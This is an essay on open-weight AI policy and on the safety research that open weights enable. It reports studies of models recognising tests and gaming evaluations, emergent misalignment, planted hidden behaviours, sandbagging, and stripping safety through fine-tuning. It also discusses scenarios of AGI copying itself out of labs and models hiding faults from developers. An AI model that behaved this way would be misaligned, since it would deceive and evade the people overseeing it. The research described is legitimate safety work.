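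Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or deep repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army and a security service. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of these latter risks than closed ones.

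He proposes three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. Without the chips, he argues, Chinese companies can't train models more powerful than American ones.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
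- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the testing rule deals with release directly. The other two would slow the strongest open-weight developers whether or not they released their weights, and would also help Anthropic commercially. Zuckerberg takes the opposite side on distillation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes him defending the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

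Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous. He doesn't say what should happen when a model fails, though a mandatory test makes little sense unless a bad result can delay or stop the release. Even a neutral test would restrict open models more, because the developer of a closed model with a worrying skill can add filters and monitoring and still sell it, while an open developer can't. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models with such safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Amodei mentions research on training models in modules as a promising way to make open models safer.

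In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce and which recommends no policies, Bengio and colleagues similarly write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". They add that this depends on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept. Two governments could therefore agree on every test result and still stop supporting open release at different points.

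Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools and models. It seems the right measure for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is already public. But small additions can accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised the yearly chance of a major attack by half a percentage point over what was available before, each might pass a test of marginal risk, but together they would raise the chance by five points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, but this would also block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download.

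Tests for dangerous capabilities suit AI models because the models improve unevenly. A model can become dangerously good at hacking long before it approaches AGI, and a rule about AGI would still allow its release. Z.ai took something like the testing approach when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Meta says it takes this approach too. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds that the company's own framework sets for the most severe risks. Both companies chose the standard, judged the result and published the weights themselves.

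### Never releasing AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) that nobody should ever release AGI or let it leak. By AGI he means a system that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of tasks while working entirely unsupervised. He distinguishes this from powerful tools that remain under human control.

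Aguirre starts by noting that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Doing so for Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. He argues that unrestricted copies of any released AGI would therefore soon circulate, giving criminals and hostile states an expert in nuclear physics, virology and computer security. He is more worried about AGI systems that obey nobody. They could earn money, rent servers, copy themselves and improve their own design, and he compares them to an invasive species that people can't eradicate once it is established. He thinks they would almost certainly replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth.

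The weakest step in Aguirre's argument is the claim that unrestricted copies would almost certainly end human control. Other people would have AGI too, and governments and large companies would have far more hardware to run it on, as Zuckerberg argued in 2024. Aguirre replies that the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so they gain less from AGI than their enemies do. He seems to discount the benefit to defenders too quickly, since they could also use thousands of tireless experts. His case is stronger where defence is inherently slow. Amodei gives the example of pandemics, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. Whether Aguirre's conclusion is right depends on how often attackers have this kind of advantage, which his essay doesn't establish.

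Aguirre disagrees with Amodei and Bostrom about what keeping AGI closed achieves. He considers the theft of an AGI's weights as bad as their release, and thinks the same of an AGI copying its own weights out of the laboratory. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Keeping AGI closed isn't enough if a laboratory can't reliably protect the weights, so Aguirre concludes that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely keep it under control.

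His essay therefore supports only half of the argument. It gives reasons never to publish AGI but does not defend publishing earlier models. When Zuckerberg's essay came out in August 2026, Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he asked how anyone expected to control something far more capable, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

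### Knowing when to stop

There is no agreed sign that AGI is near, and even definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A model could meet Legg's definition years before it could match the best human in every field. Even with an agreed definition, a developer would have to judge how far away AGI was, and forecasts have varied by decades.

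Tests of particular skills give a clearer signal, but they are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Open weights make testing harder because testers also have to predict what abilities strangers will add by fine-tuning the model, or by connecting it to better tools years later. OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before release, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

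The argument still holds despite uncertainty about when models will become dangerous. But because of that uncertainty, a cautious developer would stop releasing weights well before the estimated danger point and give up some real benefits. A developer unwilling to give them up can always say that the danger is still some way off.

### Who gains from closing

A company that stops publishing can usually charge more for its models, so outsiders have reason to doubt that safety is its motive. Musk's lawsuit raised this suspicion, alleging that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The emails give the suspicion some support, because they show a worry about losing to a competitor. In January 2018 a correspondent warned, in an analysis Musk passed on to Sutskever, that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy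 any advance and apply it at a larger scale.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't follow the path in Sutskever's email either. It released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and, according to Bengio and colleagues, no more open-weight models until gpt-oss in August 2025. So it stopped releasing weights when AGI was by most accounts far away and partly resumed when AGI was nearer. One could defend both decisions on safety grounds, because OpenAI kept its strongest models closed throughout. But the pattern also fits a company that wanted to protect its products and later faced popular open rivals.

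A commercial motive for closing models doesn't show that closing them is wrong, and openness can be profitable too. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI, but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. The commercial objection is really about who should decide when to stop releasing models openly. If the developer decides, the public has to trust its forecast, its tests and its reasons, and trust it to share the benefits after closing. Bostrom's point about commitment applies here, since a developer that has kept its freedom to close has given no guarantee. Amodei's mandatory tests and Meta's board are attempts to take the decision away from the developer. Tests required by law would do more than a board that gets its powers from the company, as long as the government publishes the standard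 and applies it to every developer.

### Closing alone

If one developer stops publishing, the others can carry on. Meta's closed period, for example, did little to limit what people could download. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American startup Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in October 2026.

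A developer whose models trail the best open ones barely reduces the danger by withholding its weights. Each of these developers can correctly say that its own release adds little, but if they all release for that reason, the policy of stopping open releases fails. Leading laboratories have more effect, because when one of them withholds the weights of a model that nobody else can match, people have to wait for the capability.

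A lasting stop needs a rule that covers every country able to produce such models. Amodei says testing would have to be global, with even the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. In 2016 Krakovna doubted that anyone could enforce either complete openness or complete secrecy, since outsiders can't easily verify how much technical information a company shares. Published weights are easier to police in one way, because a release is useful to the public only if people can find it, but an inspector who finds a forbidden release online is too late to prevent it.

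Without such a rule, a leading laboratory that keeps its weights private delays the spread of a capability by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up, which is a few months on most recent estimates.

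## What open weights give safety research and independent auditing

People who want open weights to continue indefinitely, and many who want them to stop before AGI, say that published weights let outsiders do safety research they can't do on closed models. How true this is depends on the research question. Outsiders can find out whether a model gives dangerous advice by asking it, but they usually need the weights to learn what inside the model produces that advice or how the model would behave after a stranger retrained it.

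### Levels of access

The usual terms for types of model access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access means sending text to a model and reading its output. White-box access means having the weights and everything the model computes with them. Outside-the-box access means knowing how the developer built and deployed the model, including its training data, code and internal test results. Most open-weight releases give full white-box access but little outside-the-box access.

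Prompting is enough to measure what a model can do, how often it makes things up and whether it refuses a harmful request. Even for these tests, outsiders depend on the developer. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a group that tested GPT-4's mathematics through OpenAI's website because it had no API access. The group couldn't find out which version of the model it was testing or control how random the answers were.

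Researchers can fine-tune a model through an API to study how further training changes its behavior. In June 2025 OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 megabytes of examples, half its earlier limit, and offered three training methods with a handful of settings. One team used the service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few examples designed to break its safety training, which made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on more than 50,000 ordinary examples also weakened its refusals, which should worry any company that adapts a model for its own purposes. But the service reported only a few measures of training progress, and the researchers could not see what had changed inside the model. Users were also limited to the training methods OpenAI offered.

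Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and check whether it internally separates two kinds of situation even when its answers look the same. They can then change the activations or the weights to test whether that internal difference affects behaviour. They can also calculate gradients, which measure how a slight change in the input would shift the output. Testers and attackers both use gradients to search for inputs that defeat safeguards, which is more efficient than trial and error.

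Researchers can use a model's training data to check whether the data included the questions in a test, and its checkpoints to find out when during training a behaviour appeared.

### What researchers do with the weights

Miller and colleagues studied which of these possibilities researchers actually use. They chose eight families of open models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024). For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of these roughly 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used the closed models GPT-4, Claude 3 and GPT-3. Many papers used the weights in several ways, so the shares below add to more than 100%.

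| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compression, to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

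The eighth use, prompting, works equally well on closed models, and researchers did almost nothing else with them. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight, all using versions of GPT-3.

These figures show that researchers do many things with weights that they can't do through an API. They don't show what share of AI research needs weights, because the authors left out papers that only prompted open models. Much of the research has little to do with safety. Of the papers that fine-tuned a model, 86% gave it new data, often to improve its chemistry or Chinese, for example, and compression mainly makes models cheaper to run. Examining a model's internals is closest to safety research, and about a quarter of the papers in the sample do this. The papers date from 2019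 to 2024, before most of the experiments described below.

### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

A safety test is misleading if a model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test. Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be under evaluation, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers then have to look for signs of this recognition in its activations.

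One common method compares test prompts with ordinary requests. Researchers run the model on both, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean(test prompts) − mean(ordinary requests)

If a new prompt produces activations that point strongly in the direction *v*, the model is processing it much as it processes tests. Researchers call this detector a linear probe. They can also add or subtract a multiple of *v* from the activations while the model runs to see whether its behavior changes, which is called steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses both techniques on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 also rates each answer from 0 to 3 for how openly it shows awareness of a test, so the researchers can compare what a model writes with what its activations contain.

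*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 open models from seven families. The best probe typically read a layer slightly before the middle of the network. Changing behaviour was harder than reading the signal, and took strong steering at several layers at once. The difference matters because a probe can succeed just by detecting the stilted style of test questions, even if that style has no effect on what the model does.

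Another difficulty is that nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test, so researchers have nothing to check a probe against. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gets around this with a model that emits a marker when it is in the state the researchers want to detect. They record activations at 11 points before the marker appears and score each detection method by how well it separates runs that produce the marker from runs that don't. A "model organism" here is a model with a deliberately planted trait, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

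### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. They named the effect emergent misalignment. They didn't need GPT-4o's weights to find it because they could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Research into how general the effect is, when it sets in and what causes it has depended much more on open models.

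In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and, because any fine-tuning can erode safety a little, another on secure code for comparison. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". GPT-4o showed the effect again. They ran each open model twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible, and both consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters.

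Schreiber and Goldstein could watch misalignment develop only in the open models, because those let them save a copy every few steps of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's service didn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they could only lower the learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

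OpenAI researchers, who could read GPT-4o's activations, offered an explanation of the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable. They found that harmful training strengthens features linked to misaligned characters. Turning up one "toxic persona" feature made the model behave worse, and turning it down made it behave better. Researchers outside OpenAI could not repeat this on GPT-4o without the company's help.

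Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar experiment on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice, then measured how much each feature *i* differed between the two:

Δ*ᵢ* = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy

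From the features that changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as sarcasm or manipulation. They then steered with each one by adding it to the model's activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*dᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. About a fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from the harmful training itself. Steering misaligned copies the other way with a Gemma 2 feature brought their share of misaligned answers back down to about 1%. As a check, three of the models were also steered with features drawn at random from those that had changed most, which caused almost no misalignment.

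So outsiders confirmed the main part of OpenAI's account in models that OpenAI did not build. But OpenAI's claim that a small amount of harmless training could reverse the misalignment now looks less secure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the same rapid recovery at first, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With answers of similar length, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. OpenAI used different data, so its result may still be right, but a company that plans to repair a model with a little good data now has a reason to test the repair more carefully.

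The results also conflict on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from insecure code below 200 billion parameters, whereas Vetter and colleagues got misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time from models of 7 to 27 billion. The harmful advice may have been a stronger trigger than the code, and the two teams also used different questions and training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the harmful training, when it had only read the question, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the variation therefore comes from the starting model.

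Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. The study required 104 harmful fine-tunes and 96 harmless controls under identical settings, which would be very hard to arrange through several companies' APIs.

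### The argument over black-box audits

An independent audit checks whether a system is safe and whether the developer describes it accurately. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that prompting a model is not enough to audit it. Publicly known outside audits of leading models had until then relied almost entirely on prompting. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors test what occurs to them and can miss rare failures or backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a good result may depend on a filter that someone could later remove. A developer who knows the tests can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault.

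Auditors who have a model's weights can use gradients to search for failures, study which internal processes cause them, and fine-tune the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because auditors can use it on a system of any design and the results show how the system behaves in practice. This is a fair point about commercial products, since an auditor with only the weights would learn little about the filters, hidden instructions and other software that shape what users see. A thorough audit therefore needs the finished product as well as its internals.

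Open weights solve the access problem only for open models, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. An auditor still needs the developer's permission to look inside Claude or GPT. Open models help auditors of closed models indirectly, because researchers can use them to develop and test auditing methods.

### Planting flaws for auditors to find

Researchers can't judge an auditing method on a model whose flaws are unknown, so they plant a flaw and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Early exercises used human teams, and in one from 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed, though the game involved only ten models and one auditing team. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because people who have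 learned the answer can't play the same game again.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. This training used either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

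With ordinary chat, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58%. A helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did less well. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they left the auditor slightly worse off than chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

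These results weaken the case that auditors need white-box access, but the auditor often made poor use of good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have investigated those features. The winning black-box tool also needs control over the exact format of the model's input text. Anyone with the weights has this control, but a closed service can withhold it.

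White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two black-box tools reached 15, though, so even here the auditor didn't need access to the model's internals.

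Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model and distort the comparison between tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published collections of models with planted flaws. In 80 models from one collection, the original training had lowered the average score for general conversation to 86% of the unmodified model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from that model's. They retrained each model on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what was lost. They then retested nine tools, including the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The logit lens's performance improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Testing a tool on damaged models can therefore make it look worse than it is.

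Wang and colleagues could discover this because the earlier teams had published their models. They also suggest averaging the altered weights with the originals:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(altered)

A value of *q* slightly below 1 can keep most of the planted behaviour while undoing some of the damage. It is still unclear how closely planted flaws resemble accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the flaws they planted may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model, while a flaw from ordinary training might be more spread out.

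### Experiments on the training data

Some questions require control over a model's training data from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because their training text contains many accounts of AI misbehaving. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training text differed only in what it contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The synthetic documents covered only some of these scenarios, so the researchers could test whether any effect carried over to the others.

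| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, so the effect is not simply a model copying its training data. All of these were small models choosing between two written options, and a large model that acts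 on its own for hours might respond differently.

Each model took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would be about $40,000. Some university groups could raise that much for a small model, but not what a model near the frontier would cost. Reusing other people's open work kept the cost down, since the ordinary model started from a checkpoint that an earlier project had published and the assistant training used data from Ai2's Olmo 3. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Researchers could therefore try the method on an existing open model, if its developer has published a version from before the assistant training.

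Fully open models make training data cheaper to study, because researchers can examine text that the developer has already used. Ai2 reports that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities used Olmo's weights and training data to study whether stated knowledge cutoffs are accurate. A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's information supposedly ends, and users normally have to trust the developer's stated date.

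### What the weights leave out

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, lists reproducibility as a benefit of open weights. But it acknowledges that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the data and code.

Vetter and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find out where the harmful features came from. The developers of the four models they studied had not disclosed the training data, so the team searched a million web documents from another collection. The features responded most to stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models may have learned the features from similar stories, but the team couldn't check whether the original training data contained any. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, although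 fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

Missing checkpoints cause similar problems. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examines how training a model as an assistant makes its answers more uniform. Researchers asked several models 200 questions, ten times each. Qwen3-14B's ten answers all had essentially the same meaning for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the version without assistant training. The researchers wanted to know which stage of training was responsible, but Alibaba had not published a Qwen3 checkpoint from between the stages.

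Many researchers still use closed models. Miller and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to be closed, and that researchers can use them without setting up any hardware. Most of the open models in their sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few graphics chips. The best open models give outsiders something closer to the frontier to study. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that DeepSeek-R1 did this in 2025. Research on open models also often relies on closed ones. The auditor in AuditBench was a Claude model, and a GPT model graded answers in several of the studies above.

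A finding from one family of models may not hold for another. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mistral-7B gave uniform answers to only 1% of the questions and a small Llama model to 5.5%, far below Qwen3-14B. Emergent misalignment also varies between models, and the main AuditBench results come from a single Llama model. Some effects carry over to closed systems. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. The researchers could test the GPT models because OpenAI sells fine-tuning. When a result concerns activations, the developer of a closed model has to run the check itself or give someone else the access to do so.

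## Whether the research value lasts as systems near AGI

Outsiders' research on open-weight models does the most good if it also applies to the more capable systems that come later. People who want developers to stop publishing weights before AGI often expect this benefit to shrink, or expect researchers to get the access they need another way. Whether they are right depends partly on what researchers want from a model. Those who want to study it often need its weights, while those who want it to do research for them mainly need the best model they can get.

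### Why the value might fall

Open-weight models trail the best public models by two to six months on most estimates, and public models trail the ones laboratories use internally. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, expects this second gap to be three to six months. Together, these lags would put open models five to twelve months behind the laboratories' internal models, which matter most for safety. If an AI first goes badly wrong inside a laboratory, outside researchers will be studying older models.

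Earlier models are good enough for research if they differ from the newest one only in degree, but some dangerous behavior may appear only above a certain level of ability. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, divides alignment failures by whether the AI tries to stop people from noticing and fixing them. An AI can hide a fault only if it knows roughly what its developers look for, so this behavior may appear first in models that nobody outside the developer can download. The evidence from open models is mixed. Emergent misalignment from insecure code appeared consistently only in two very large open models, but researchers have found internal signs that models with as few as 7 billion parameters recognize when they are being tested. Open models therefore let researchers practice on early forms of some frontier problems,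 but probably not all.

Cost is another limit. Holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights alone takes 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $70 an hour, or about $50,000 a month. A university group might afford a few days of experiments at that price, but full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory, and a study like AuditBench needs dozens of altered copies. Researchers can pay a hosting company to run the model, but then they usually get only its answers. If the best open models keep growing, many academics won't be able to afford to study them, even though the weights are open.

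A newer worry is that AI will do much of the research. A safety group that relies on AI for most of its work could lose more from using a weaker AI than from having no weights to examine.

### The model access gap

Nardo's July 2026 essay is about this last worry. Nardo uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models a laboratory's staff can use and those available to outside safety researchers, auditors, forecasters, grantmakers and similar groups. Nardo does not count the general public or rival laboratories among these outsiders, so the essay is not an argument for open weights.

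The argument is about uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research. If *U*(*T*) is the uplift from the best internal model at time *T*, and outsiders use models that are δ months older, the insiders' advantage is

*U*(*T*) / *U*(*T* − δ)

If uplift grows exponentially and outsiders stay a fixed time behind, the ratio of insiders' uplift to outsiders' stays the same. For example, if uplift doubles every six months and outsiders are three months behind, insiders always have about 1.4 times as much. But if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the same three-month lag produces a larger ratio each year.

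Nardo illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The last column below divides the internal figure by each of the outsiders' figures.

| Date in the forecast | Uplift from the best internal model | From a model 3 months older | From a model 6 months older | Insiders' advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
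| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 to 190 times |

Nardo concludes that the advantage might grow from 2 times to 60 times. Both are rough figures from within the table's range. Nardo also thinks the table overstates the gap, because it measures software research, and AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than that.

The very large numbers come from the last nine months of the forecast, when uplift rises from 3.3 to 1,700 as AI passes the top human experts and becomes superintelligent. Estimates of present uplift are much smaller. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, published a survey about the value of AI tools at work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. On those figures, someone with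 year-old tools in March 2026 produced about two thirds as much value as someone with current ones. By March 2027 the figure would be four fifths, so a one-year lag would matter less. These estimates are self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size. Still, Nardo's case depends on a sharp acceleration, which respondents did not forecast for the year to March 2027.

Nardo lists five causes of the gap, starting with the most serious:

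- **Non-release.** A laboratory never sells its best model, or offers it only to partners such as the military. In late June 2026 the public could not buy the most powerful models at any price.
- **Deployment lag.** Staff get a model months before anyone else. Nardo expects this lag to grow as governments get more involved in release decisions and models need more vetting.
- **Safeguards.** Outsiders' requests run into filters and refusals that may not apply to staff.
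- **Cost and rate limits.** Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as staff do. Nardo is fairly relaxed about this, because philanthropists could pay if laboratories charged no markup.
- **Elicitation.** Staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks. Nardo thinks a model trained for a laboratory's work will usually do outsiders' work well too.

Open weights help with the last three, at least for researchers who can pay for hardware. They don't help with non-release, and using them lengthens the lag because open models trail public closed ones.

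One commenter doubted that companies could keep growing revenue exponentially without selling better models. Nardo had written that the Claude Mythos generation, then Anthropic's strongest model line, might plausibly be the last on general sale, and in reply put the chance at about 10%. Anthropic has since sold stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which supports the objection so far. Another commenter answered that a company could keep its largest model private and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs. Customers would still see steady improvement, but outsiders would never get the best system.

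Nardo had also not heard safety researchers complain about refusals, but several then did. One commenter argued that the essay focused too much on using AI. People who study AI need to fine-tune models, read their internals and write the opening of a model's answer themselves, and the commenter thought this access mattered about as much as being able to use the models. This objection is the most relevant to open weights. A small gap between internal and public models would give outsiders better research assistants, but an ordinary API wouldn't let them read even the best model's activations.

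### How much happens inside a laboratory

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

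METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

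METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers think of ideas and write code, but they need computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by only 46%. Progress becomes twice as fast if research compute doubles too. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, so Tadepalli credits part of the acceleration to that purchase. One could reply that AI caused the purchase. The disagreement matters for policy because limits on research compute look more useful on Tadepalli's account.

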